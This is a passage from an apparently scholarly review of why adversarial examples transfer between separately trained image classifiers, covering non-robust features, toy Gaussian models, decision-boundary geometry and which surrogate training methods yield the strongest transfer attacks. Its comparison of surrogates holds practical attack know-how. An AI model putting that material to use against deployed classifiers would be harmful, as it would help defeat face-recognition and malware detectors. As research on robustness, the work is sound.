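The fixed-rule results are lower but more convincing. With random labels, the attack can push a robust feature slightly towards the target class, and a network may learn from that change. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that such changes could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. Under the fixed rule, the visible content of the image consistently predicts the wrong answer, so a network that relied on it would label dogs as frogs and score close to zero on normal images. Instead, the CIFAR-10 network gave the correct class 43.7% of the time and the shifted class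 16.2% of the time.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which should rely much less on fragile features. A new network trained on the resulting fixed-rule images had 5.8% accuracy on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it learned mainly from the images' visible content.

Other researchers have reproduced the main result, though with lower figures. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, obtained 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, obtained 33.2% with the fixed rule and a larger ℓ2 budget, and 23.7% with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In the ℓ∞ version, the network gave the shifted class 40.4% of the time, more often than the correct one. The finding that networks can learn from fragile features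 alone looks solid, but whether they rely on them more than on robust ones seems to depend on the set-up.

The second network might simply have copied the first. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, the original team (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the images cannot just encode the first network's parameters. The second network may well have copied the first one's features, but that would help it on new, unperturbed images only if those features generalise, which is what the team set out to show.

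Nakkiran also objects that the definition of non-robust features is vacuous because it implies that every distribution has them. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile one that gives the same values on ordinary data and different values on perturbed data. The objection seems right about the definition, but it does not explain the experiment's result. Engstrom and colleagues consider a similar construction, in which a useless fragile part is added to a useful robust feature. An attack would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the fixed-rule images would connect the robust part with the wrong label and fail on normal images.

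To connect these features to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five architectures on the fixed-rule images made with ResNet-50. They also measured how often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinary networks of each architecture. Architectures that learned more from the relabelled images, as measured by accuracy on normal test images, were also fooled more often. The same was true of targeted attacks. This is expected if transfer comes from shared fragile features. However, the evidence is only five data points from one source network, and an architecture that processes images much as ResNet-50 does might score high on both measures because of that similarity.

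### An illustration with two Gaussian classes

A simple example makes it possible to calculate how shared data produce aligned gradients. It is an illustration and not a realistic model of images. Suppose that an input x consists of d measurements, and that for an input with label y

x ~ N(yμ, σ²I)

The two classes are then round clouds of points centred on μ and −μ, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in every measurement. Each model is trained on n labelled examples, and its weight vector w is the average of y·x over them. It predicts +1 if w·x is positive and −1 otherwise. A model's input gradient always lies along w, so the gradient alignment R of two models is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors.

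Averaging gives each model the true μ plus some sampling noise:

w = μ + (σ/√n) z

Here z is a list of d independent standard normal numbers. If two models learn from separate samples, their noise is unrelated and mostly cancels in the dot product, so w·w′ ≈ ‖μ‖². The noise does not cancel in the length of each vector, and ‖w‖² ≈ ‖μ‖² + σ²d/n. Dividing the first by the second gives

R ≈ 1 / (1 + σ²d / (n‖μ‖²))

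The accuracy is Φ(c‖μ‖/σ), where c is the cosine of the angle between w and μ, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Because c ≈ ‖μ‖/‖w‖, c² ≈ R, so the same sample size determines both accuracy and alignment.

The table uses d = 1000, σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 2. The last two columns give the victim's error rate under an ℓ2 attack with ε = 4, including inputs it got wrong before the attack. For comparison, two inputs from the same class are typically about 45 apart.

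| Examples per model (n) | Accuracy | R | Error, white-box attack | Error, surrogate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 73% | 0.09 | 100% | 41% |
| 250 | 92% | 0.50 | 100% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 0.80 | 99% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 0.98 | 98% | 97% |

With 25 training examples each, the two models are clearly better than chance, but their gradients are nearly at right angles. With 10,000 each, the surrogate attack does almost as well as the white-box attack, even though the models share no training examples.

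Alignment would follow from high accuracy here even if the models' errors were not independent. If both weight vectors have a cosine of c with μ, the angle between them is at most twice the angle each makes with μ, and therefore

R ≥ 2c² − 1

At the accuracy in the bottom row, c² is 0.976, so R must be at least 0.95 however the models were trained. Only one direction separates the classes in this example, so any linear model that comes close to the best possible accuracy must have a weight vector that points nearly along it.

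Models trained on different subsets of a real dataset sometimes learn similar weights. Goodfellow shows two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of the 3s and 7s in MNIST, and their weights look much alike.

### Equal accuracy from different features

When a task is easy, high accuracy constrains the direction much less. Suppose the first 500 measurements contain a signal of length 3 and the last 500 contain another of the same length. A model that uses only the first half and a model that uses only the second half are each right 99.87% of the time. The best possible model uses both halves and is right 99.999% of the time, a difference an ordinary test set could hardly detect. But R between the two half-models is 0 because no measurement affects both, so a surrogate attack built on one would have no effect on the other at any budget.

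This agrees with the bound, since c² is now 1/2 and 2c² − 1 is 0. Plain averaging would recover both halves of the signal, but other training methods might not, especially if they stop improving once they have fitted the training examples. Something similar may explain why the two weakly regularised digit SVMs had poorly aligned gradients despite their low test error.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, produced superposition in small neural networks. A network in superposition represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Each network had to decide which of several classes had the most evidence, after squeezing all the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. Because the directions overlap, adding a little evidence for one class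 also changes the scores of others, and projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks exploit this.

All of the networks reached more than 95% accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues trained them on three kinds of data, and in each case tested attacks between networks that had learned from the same distribution and differed in their random starting point:

- With independent evidence for each class, the networks arranged the classes in different ways, and 5% of attacks transferred.
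- With the classes' evidence tied together in pairs, the arrangements were partly the same, and 33% transferred.
- With the classes in a fixed ring and neighbours often appearing together, the arrangements were nearly identical, and 98% transferred.

This case shows that networks trained separately on the same distribution can all reach high accuracy without arriving at the same internal solution. The data also need enough structure to push them towards it.

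Natural images may well have that structure. Stevinson and colleagues compared how the directions for different classes overlapped in vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, that had different random starts. The overlap patterns had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 across four image datasets, and classes such as cat and dog were close together. However, the comparison covers only the final layer, and similar overlap there does not guarantee that attacks will transfer at a similar rate.

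Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. The fragility would then come from how networks store features rather than from fragile patterns in the data. In their account, an attack slightly activates many useful features that overlap with the one it targets. A new network would then learn something real from relabelled images because the perturbations contain combinations of useful features. Their evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes from toy models, because they could not directly control superposition in a real network. A surrogate attacker can succeed under either explanation, as long as the same data lead both networks to the same weaknesses.

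### Adversarial examples that exploit no shared feature

Nakkiran showed that adversarial examples do not have to use generalising features. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, plus ten more that differed only in their random starting point. He then changed PGD so that each step made the first network more confident in a chosen wrong class and the other ten more confident in the correct one. The resulting images still fooled the first network almost every time. An attack on a newly trained ResNet-18 counts as successful if that network predicts the same chosen wrong class.

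| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network | Accuracy after training on fixed-rule images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Modified attack, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget of 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Modified attack, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The last column comes from repeating the relabelled-image experiment. Networks trained on the modified attack's images learned almost nothing about the correct labels. Crawford and colleagues found the same, with 7.8% accuracy under the fixed rule and 11.3% with random labels.

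Nakkiran calls adversarial examples of this kind bugs, and he gives a toy case in which the data have no fragile direction. Each image is either all black or all white, apart from some pixel noise, and 10% have the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. Nakkiran also trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer on almost all test images. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

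Engstrom and colleagues accept that bugs exist and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They point out that Nakkiran's images neither transfer nor teach a new network anything, so the images fall on the same trend line as the five architectures. This reply seems right about transfer, and Nakkiran's result arguably strengthens the case that features cause transfer.

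Nakkiran's result still matters for how close a surrogate attack can come to a white-box one, because an attacker with full access can exploit the victim's bugs as well as its features, and a surrogate has different bugs. Even with ordinary PGD, only about half of his targeted examples under the ℓ∞ budget transferred to a new network with the same architecture and training images as the attacked one.

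Crawford and colleagues estimated how common bugs are among ordinary PGD examples. They attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and measured how much each successful perturbation changed the average output of four other networks with the same architecture but different random starts. They counted a perturbation as a bug if it had hardly any effect on that average. Bugs made up 64.3% of the successful examples at a budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

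This is a second reason, besides the geometry of flat boundaries, to expect relative success to rise with the budget. At very small budgets, a white-box attacker often wins by exploiting weaknesses specific to one network, whereas at larger budgets PGD mostly changes features the networks share. However, all five networks had the same architecture and training set, so a surrogate trained on other data may not share some of these features.

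Adversarial perturbations designed not to transfer (bugs) are also easy to undo. Crawford and colleagues made both these and ordinary PGD examples with a budget of 16/255, then applied the kinds of random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training. About 86% of the examples designed not to transfer went back to the correct label, compared with fewer than 5% of the PGD examples.

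### Features that help only one kind of training

The relabelled-image experiments used supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the same fragile features help networks that learn without labels. They tested three such methods:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image.
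- Masked-image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise from an image.

They built one training set that contained mainly the fragile features of an ordinary supervised network, and another that contained mainly the robust features of an adversarially trained one. They trained models on each set with four methods, including supervised learning, then fitted a simple linear classifier to the learned features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with normal training images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for fragile ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134.

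The failure also occurred in the other direction. A contrastive learner reached 60.0% accuracy from the fragile features of another contrastive model, while a supervised network reached only 18.7% from the same images. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with three different architectures, but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive network with the same architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training and not "real" features of the images.

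Whether to call these features real is partly a matter of definition. Ilyas and colleagues claim only that the features predict labels, and training without labels rewards a model less for learning a faint pattern whose main use is to predict them. In practice, it seems more important that the argument requires the surrogate and the victim to have learned in a similar way, as well as from the same distribution of images. An attacker with excellent data but the wrong kind of surrogate could do badly.

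Part of the transfer gap comes from the attack rather than the features. When Li and colleagues attacked a contrastive model using its own training loss, classification accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler loss, which pushed the model's internal representation of the perturbed image away from that of the original, reduced accuracy to 33.2%. Li and colleagues say that the distinction between kinds of training is not absolute.

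### Fragile pieces of robust patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that robust and non-robust features are often entangled. A small perturbation can't easily change the shape of a whole dog, but it can easily change the texture of the dog's nose. A network that recognises dogs partly by that texture relies on a fragile feature, even though the texture is part of a pattern people can see.

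To test this, Springer and colleagues trained networks on relabelled adversarial images, so that they would learn mainly fragile features. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt to contain only the features an adversarially trained network uses. They made each rebuilt image by adjusting an unrelated one until that network's internal representation of it matched its representation of the original. If fragile and robust features were unrelated, the networks trained on fragile features should have done no better than chance.

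With random labels, they scored between 21% and 23% on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images, where chance is 10%. With fixed-rule labels, which rule out the leak that Goh described, they scored only 11% to 14%. The evidence was stronger on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where fixed-rule training gave 22% to 24% and chance is 11%. Some entanglement therefore seems to exist, but the CIFAR-10 results don't establish how much of a network's fragility it explains.

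Entanglement would also explain why robust training sets lose most of their benefit under stronger attacks. Ilyas and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 training set from the features of a robust network. A network trained on it in the ordinary way had 48% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.25, compared with 4% for one trained on normal images. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 was 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network that supplied the features kept 61.6%.

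Li and colleagues took such shortfalls as evidence that data are not the only source of vulnerability. Crawford and colleagues found that bugs accounted for less than 10% of the successful attacks at that budget. They suggest that the new network had again learned fragile features from images meant to contain only robust ones, because the robust patterns contain fragile pieces.

If a robust pattern has many fragile pieces, two networks can recognise the same dog from different pieces. Springer and colleagues found signs of this when they tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from another network's features. It classified 58.3% of the images correctly when the other network was also an ordinary ResNet-50, and 79.9% when the other network was slightly robust. Ordinary networks thus appear to have less in common with one another than with a slightly robust network.

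*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports an even sharper contrast in its maps of the pixels an attacker can use. Maps from two ordinary classifiers had a similarity close to zero, while maps from adversarially trained classifiers were consistently similar, even across architectures. Plain PGD examples also transferred better among the adversarially trained classifiers than between other pairs.

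## How near each other separately trained models place their decision boundaries

If two models rely on the same non-robust features, their predictions should change at nearly the same points in input space. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) checked this in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* by moving in a straight line from each test image and recording where each model's prediction changed.

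### Distances along three directions

A decision boundary in hundreds of dimensions is too complicated to map in full, so Tramèr and colleagues chose three directions from each image:

- The adversarial direction leads to an adversarial example computed on the surrogate.
- The between-class direction leads to the nearest test image with a different label.
- The random direction leads to an input with random pixel values that the model puts in a different class.

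They moved along each line in ℓ2 steps of 0.05 until the surrogate's prediction changed, and did the same for the victim. The gap between the boundaries is the difference between the two distances.

If the surrogate's boundary is at a distance m along the line, the victim's boundary is at most m plus the gap away. A perturbation at least that long crosses both boundaries, and it fools both models unless the victim's answer changes back further out. If the gap is smaller than m, an attacker who can use a perturbation of length 2m, twice the smallest that fools the surrogate along this line, can therefore fool the victim too.

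Tramèr and colleagues trained a logistic regression, an SVM and a fully connected neural network on both MNIST and the Drebin malware data. For most pairs of models, the average gap between the two decision boundaries was smaller than the average distance from a data point to the boundary in all three directions. On MNIST, for example, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 away from the data points in the between-class direction, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from it. The gaps were much larger in adversarial directions computed on the SVM. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this exception to the way their SVM handled ten classes, which changed the attacker's optimisation problem.

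They also tested a network with adversarial training. The surrogate was an ordinary network whose boundary was on average 1.64 away in the adversarial direction. The average gap between the surrogate's boundary and the victim's was 0.32 when the victim was another ordinary network and almost twice as large, 0.63, when it was adversarially trained. A perturbation therefore had to be on average 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27 long to cross both the surrogate's boundary and the adversarially trained network's. The attack used perturbations of length 5, more than twice what it needed.

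A length of 5 is large for a digit image, since it means a root-mean-square change of about 0.18 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. With a budget of 2, the attack would still have reached the ordinary victim's boundary on average (1.64 + 0.32 = 1.96), but not the adversarially trained victim's. These figures are averages over images, so a small gap does not guarantee transfer for any particular image.

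These gaps are consistent with the flat-boundary geometry described earlier. If both models' boundaries are flat and lie at the same distance m from the input, the victim's boundary is m/R away along the surrogate's gradient, where R is the gradient alignment. The gap is therefore m(1/R − 1). With m = 1.64, a gap of 0.32 corresponds to an alignment of about 0.84, and a gap of 0.63 to about 0.72. Where boundaries are close to flat, measuring how near they are to each other is largely equivalent to measuring how well the gradients align.

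Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adversarial training mostly damaged the gradients a white-box attacker uses and left the boundary roughly where it was, but this doesn't hold for stronger forms of the defence. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest ℓ2 perturbations that would fool two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation length of 0.5, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 65% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter.

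### How many directions lead to an error

Tramèr and colleagues counted how many mutually perpendicular directions around an image lead to an error, because two models with only one narrow adversarial direction each would rarely share it.

Their method uses the linear approximation again. Let g be the model's input gradient, and suppose the answer changes once the loss has risen by γ. The shortest perturbation that achieves this points along g and has length γ/‖g‖₂. An attacker with a larger budget ε can afford to move at an angle to g, as long as the cosine of that angle is at least

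a = γ / (ε‖g‖₂)

The lemma gives the largest number k of mutually perpendicular directions that meet this condition in d dimensions:

k = min(⌊1/a²⌋, d)

The brackets mean rounding down. By Pythagoras, the squared cosines between g and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so if each is at least a², there can be no more than 1/a² of them. To reach that number, take k perpendicular directions and rotate them together until g makes the same angle with every one. Each cosine is then 1/√k, which is at least a.

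A budget three times the minimum gives 9 directions, and a budget ten times the minimum gives 100. A larger budget therefore gives two models' adversarial regions much more room to overlap.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on two pairs of MNIST networks, with perturbations limited to an ℓ2 norm of 5. They also tried attacks that used random mixtures of the directions they had found.

| Type of network | Directions that fooled the surrogate | Of these, also fooled the victim | Mixtures that fooled the surrogate | Mixtures that fooled the victim |
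|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The direction counts are averages per image. More than half of the directions transferred between the fully connected networks, but only about 15% did between the convolutional ones. The mixtures transferred much better, probably because every direction is partly aligned with the gradient, and mixing them produces a perturbation closer to the gradient than any single direction.

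Paiton and colleagues found a flaw in the counts. Tramèr and colleagues clipped every pixel to the valid range from 0 to 1 before showing the perturbed images to the networks, and this changes the angles between the perturbations. For example, if two pixels are black, with value 0, the changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but clipping turns the second into (1, 0), which is at 45 degrees to the first. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular. The figures of 44 and 25 are therefore unreliable as measures of dimension. The success rates of the mixtures are less affected, because they come from images that the networks misclassified.

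Tramèr and colleagues avoided the problem in their malware test by dividing an app's most influential yes-or-no features into separate groups and changing up to 10 features at a time. Changes to separate groups are perpendicular because they have no features in common. On average, changes to 42 groups fooled the surrogate, and 22 of these also fooled the victim.

Large adversarial regions also exist for photographs. Paiton and colleagues searched for up to 50 perpendicular adversarial directions per image while keeping pixel values valid, and they found all 50 for each of their 100 CIFAR-10 images. They found fewer than 30 for over 95% of MNIST images. With an ℓ∞ budget, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports more than 50 directions for 30% of images on Inception v3, a common image classifier. However, these counts describe individual networks. Paiton and colleagues also found similar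 boundary distances in two ordinary networks with different architectures, but two boundaries can be equally far from an image and lie in different directions.

### Shifting inputs towards the other class's average

Tramèr and colleagues proved that, under some conditions, different models share adversarial examples. The perturbation in their theorem depends only on the data. It moves each input away from the average of its own class and towards the average of the other. This shift will fool a model on at least some inputs if the model's last layer separates the classes at least partly along the line between their average features, and if the shift in the input produces a similar shift in the features.

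In symbols, let the labels be y = +1 and y = −1, and let μ be half the difference between the average input of class +1 and that of class −1. The perturbation is

δ = −ε y μ / ‖μ‖₂

Write the model as f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, where φ(x) stands for the features that the last layer receives, and the sign of f gives the answer. Let μ_φ be half the difference between the two classes' average features, and let Δ be the cosine of the angle between w and μ_φ. The change in the features splits into a part along μ_φ and a part perpendicular to it:

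φ(x + δ) − φ(x) = −y s μ_φ + t μ_⊥

Here μ_⊥ is perpendicular to μ_φ and has the same length, while s and t measure how far the features move in each direction. If Δ is much larger than the model's error rate, and

E[s] ≥ 1 + (√(1 − Δ²) / Δ) · E|t|

then the shifted inputs fool the model with a probability above zero. The published theorem has 1 − Δ in place of √(1 − Δ²). This looks like a slip, because a unit vector with a cosine of Δ to one direction can have a cosine of up to √(1 − Δ²) to a perpendicular one.

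The reason is easiest to see when the classes are equally common. The score y·f(x) is positive when the model is right, and its average over ordinary inputs is w·μ_φ. A shift with s = 1 and t = 0 lowers every score by w·μ_φ, which brings the average to zero. Scores that average zero can't all be positive, so the model can't be right on every shifted input. The last term in the condition allows for the worst case, in which the sideways movement raises the scores.

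This guarantees some errors, but not a particular number. Tramèr and colleagues measured how many occur on the 3s and 7s in MNIST, with an ℓ2 budget of 4. The last column uses the published condition.

| Model | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on shifted images | Δ | Condition on the features met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | yes |
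| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | no |

Every linear or quadratic model that Tramèr and colleagues found without a positive Δ had low accuracy. They conclude that any accurate linear model and any accurate quadratic model for this task will have adversarial examples in common. This is similar to the example with two Gaussian classes, where accuracy also forces models to share a weakness. The corrected condition is stricter, though. At Δ = 0.51, the factor multiplying E|t| rises from 0.96 to 1.69, and it is unclear whether the quadratic model still meets the condition. The linear model is unaffected because its features are the pixels themselves, so t is zero.

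The convolutional network lost the least accuracy even though it had the highest Δ, because its features did not preserve the direction of the shift. In malware detection, changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 features also cut accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

An attacker who can sample the victim's data distribution could carry out this attack without training a surrogate. The attack is crude, and some of the shifted digits show a faint trace of another digit, but it gives a rough lower limit on how much access to the distribution helps an attacker.

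Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) prove a related theorem for linear classifiers trained on separate samples in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*. If the samples are large and two such classifiers are right and confident on most of their own training examples, a single direction is very likely to be adversarial for both on a large share of those examples. The direction comes from the linear classifier that separates those examples by the widest margin. That classifier's weight vector is a weighted sum of examples from one class minus a weighted sum of examples from the other, so any linear classifier that gets those examples right has a weight vector that points partly the same way.

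The theorem does not limit how far the input has to move, which reduces its usefulness to an attacker. The attacker may also fail to find the shared direction. Charles and colleagues illustrate this with two linear classifiers that separate the same points correctly, but where moving in the quickest direction across either boundary never crosses the other.

### Two accurate models that do not share adversarial examples

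Adversarial examples computed on one model do not always fool another, even when both models have low error on the task and both are vulnerable to adversarial examples. These results suggest that they would, and Tramèr and colleagues proposed that hypothesis, then disproved it with a small change to the 3s and 7s. If it were true, a model could resist surrogate attacks only by also resisting white-box attacks.

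On the original digits, a linear and a quadratic model both scored over 98%, and more than 60% of adversarial examples with an ℓ2 length of 4 transferred between them. The researchers then replaced two pixels in the centre of each image with values u and v, which could be negative. These values have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7, an exclusive-or (XOR) pattern in which neither value alone indicates the digit.

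A linear model adds up pixel values with fixed weights. If pixels u and v are each positive in half of the 3s and half of the 7s, neither helps such a model, and it continues to use the strokes of the digit. A quadratic model can also multiply pixels together, and the product uv alone predicts the label perfectly because it is negative for every 3 and positive for every 7.

Both models are accurate and both are easy to attack, but in different ways:

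- The attack on the linear model changes the strokes. It leaves the sign of uv alone, so the quadratic model still gives the right answer.
- The attack on the quadratic model reverses the sign of uv, for which it is enough to change the sign of one of the two pixels. The linear model gives those pixels almost no weight and is unaffected.

An attacker has to combine the two perturbations to fool both models. The class-means theorem does not help here. Both u and v average zero in both classes, so shifting an image towards the other class's average leaves both pixels unchanged.

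The two models learned from the same images and could use the same pixels, so attacks can fail to transfer even when both models learn from the same distribution, have low error and are vulnerable. But the example is artificial, and it depends on a surrogate too simple to represent what the victim learned. A second quadratic model would presumably learn the same product. An attacker who suspects such a mismatch can try several kinds of surrogate.

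Tramèr and colleagues left open whether real datasets behave like this. Demontis and colleagues found a close case in malware detection, where attacks built on a neural network rarely fooled a ridge classifier trained on the same collection of apps.

### If the boundaries are similar, why do the models disagree?

Some researchers doubt that similar boundaries explain transfer at all. Two models with nearly the same boundaries should misclassify an adversarial example in the same way, but the victim often assigns it a different wrong class from the surrogate's. Attacks may also transfer easily from model A to model B but seldom from B to A, even though similarity is the same in both directions. In the experiments by Charles and colleagues, for example, adversarial examples computed on neural networks often fooled SVMs, while those computed on SVMs fooled neural networks only slightly more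 often than random noise did.

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, reply that it is a mistake to think about the boundaries as a whole. Given a clean input x, a changed input x′ fools the victim if and only if x and x′ are on different sides of one of the victim's boundaries. The position of the surrogate's boundary matters only because it affects which x′ the attacker chooses.

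This is true almost by definition, but it answers both objections. Suppose the surrogate's boundary along some line is at distance 1 and the victim's is at 2. An example that stops just past the surrogate's boundary does not fool the victim. If the models swap roles, an example that stops just past 2 has already crossed the boundary at 1, so it fools both. The gap is 1 in either case, yet transfer works in only one direction. The wrong class can also differ, because two models can have nearly the same boundary for "cat" while one labels the region beyond it "dog" and the other labels it "fox".

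Adversarial examples can transfer between models whose internal workings differ. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider two networks that compute the same output for every input but represent it differently internally. Any change to the input affects both outputs identically, so every ordinary adversarial example transfers, but a perturbation added to one network's internal representation usually fails to transfer to the other. They found the same contrast among ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, although the perturbations they used were unusually large.

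Katzir and Elovici argue that an attacker who must not fail, such as someone trying to get past face recognition at an airport, can't rely on transfer. They trained a surrogate and 100 victims on MNIST with the same architecture and training images, so only the random starting weights differed. For each of 1,000 images, they computed 100 adversarial examples on the surrogate. On average, an example fooled only 8% of the victims. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, the figure was 36%. They also compared pairs of examples computed in the same way on two CIFAR-10 surrogates. After they excluded pairs that fooled no victim, the outcome was the same for both surrogates in only 27% of cases.

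Katzir and Elovici's attack method helps explain their low transfer rates. It moves along the surrogate's boundary, so its examples leave almost no margin, like the smallest-possible perturbations in earlier experiments. The victim's boundary will often be further away, because the attack selects directions in which the surrogate's boundary is unusually near. Tramèr and colleagues obtained high transfer rates by going well past the surrogate's boundary. Katzir and Elovici's results are good evidence that the outcome of a minimal perturbation is hard to predict, but weak evidence about an attacker who uses the whole perturbation budget.

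### Boundaries around a curved sheet of data

In *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Chen and Liu (2023) propose that separately trained models put their boundaries in similar locations because of the shape of the data. They assume that natural images lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a curved sheet of paper in a room. Most combinations of pixel values look like noise and lie off the manifold.

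In their model, a classifier with two classes, A and B, is the product of two functions, f(x) = h(x) · p(x). The first depends on which class's region of the sheet is nearer:

h(x) = (d_B − d_A) / (d_B + d_A)

Here d_A and d_B are the distances from x to the regions that the classifier has learned to associate with A and B. The second depends on the distance D from x to the sheet:

p(x) = (r − D) / (r + D)

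This equals 1 on the sheet, falls to 0 at a distance r, and is negative beyond that. The answer can therefore change only if the input moves along the sheet towards the other class or leaves the sheet by more than r. Chen and Liu assume that the classes are at least twice the perturbation budget apart, which rules out the first case for any input inside a region the classifier has learned. Every adversarial example for such an input must therefore leave the sheet by more than r.

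If the surrogate and the victim have the same r, their predictions change at the same distance from the sheet, and all of these adversarial examples transfer. This holds even where the surrogate has learned the wrong class, because its h can be wrong while its p is right. Chen and Liu use this to explain why inaccurate surrogates can work, as in the attack on MetaMind's digit classifier.

If the sheet is sharply curved, an input may not be able to get a distance r away from it. In a tightly pleated sheet, for example, neighbouring folds can be less than 2r apart. An input that moves off one fold then gets too close to the next before it is r away from the first, and may have no adversarial example within the budget. Chen and Liu measure curvature by how far perpendicular lines can extend from the sheet before lines from different points meet. For a circle, this distance is the radius, since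 the lines meet at the centre. They prove that if r is smaller than this distance, every natural input has an adversarial example off the sheet.

They think the folded regions are one reason transfer attacks succeed less often than other black-box attacks. But an input that can't be moved far enough from the sheet is equally safe from a white-box attack on the same victim, so curvature alone would lower both success rates without lowering relative success. A difference between the two attacks requires something else, such as a surrogate with a smaller r than the victim, whose adversarial examples stop short of the victim's boundary.

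Chen and Liu also assume in their model that both classifiers have learned the same distance r around the same sheet, which is what most needs explaining. When they replace these classifiers with neural networks that approximate them, they can prove only that the victim becomes much less confident, not that its answer changes.

According to a more recent paper, *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026), different models' boundaries tend to line up near the sheet, and multi-step attacks transfer badly because they drift away from it. In Chen and Liu's model, by contrast, attacks transfer because they leave the sheet. Tramèr and colleagues found small gaps between boundaries even in random directions, which lead far from any natural digit. This counts against the newer account, though only for simple models on simple data. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) offers some evidence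 for that account. Single-step attacks built on a surrogate trained to imitate other models' outputs transferred well, while PGD attacks transferred less well. Maps of the surrogate's boundaries around an example image showed that it had failed to learn the more distant ones.

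## Why the most accurate surrogate is not always the best one

In experiments with image classifiers, once a surrogate is reasonably accurate, its accuracy is a poor guide to how well its attacks work on the victim, and some standard ways of raising accuracy make the surrogate much worse. An attacker might expect the most accurate surrogate to work best when both models learn from the same data, because the shared-data argument requires both to generalise well.

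### Test accuracy and transfer

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 in many different ways and used them to attack four ordinary networks with other architectures. Besides ordinary and adversarial training, their methods included:

- Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels.
- CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes the labels.
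- A gradient penalty, which adds the length of the input gradient to the training loss.
- Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss.
- A Jacobian penalty, which discourages the class scores from changing quickly with the input.

The table shows how often PGD examples from these surrogates fooled a VGG-16 network under three ℓ∞ budgets. The mixup and CutMix rows are for the strongest versions tested.

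| Surrogate's training | Test accuracy | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 42.3% | 71.4% | 90.6% |
| Mixup | 96.1% | 15.5% | 27.6% | 49.1% |
| CutMix | 95.9% | 10.8% | 15.7% | 28.6% |
| Mild adversarial training | 94.3% | 50.3% | 82.7% | 95.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 92.8% | 55.6% | 93.2% | 99.7% |
| SAM | 95.2% | 64.3% | 94.1% | 99.7% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 95.2% | 70.1% | 96.6% | 99.9% |

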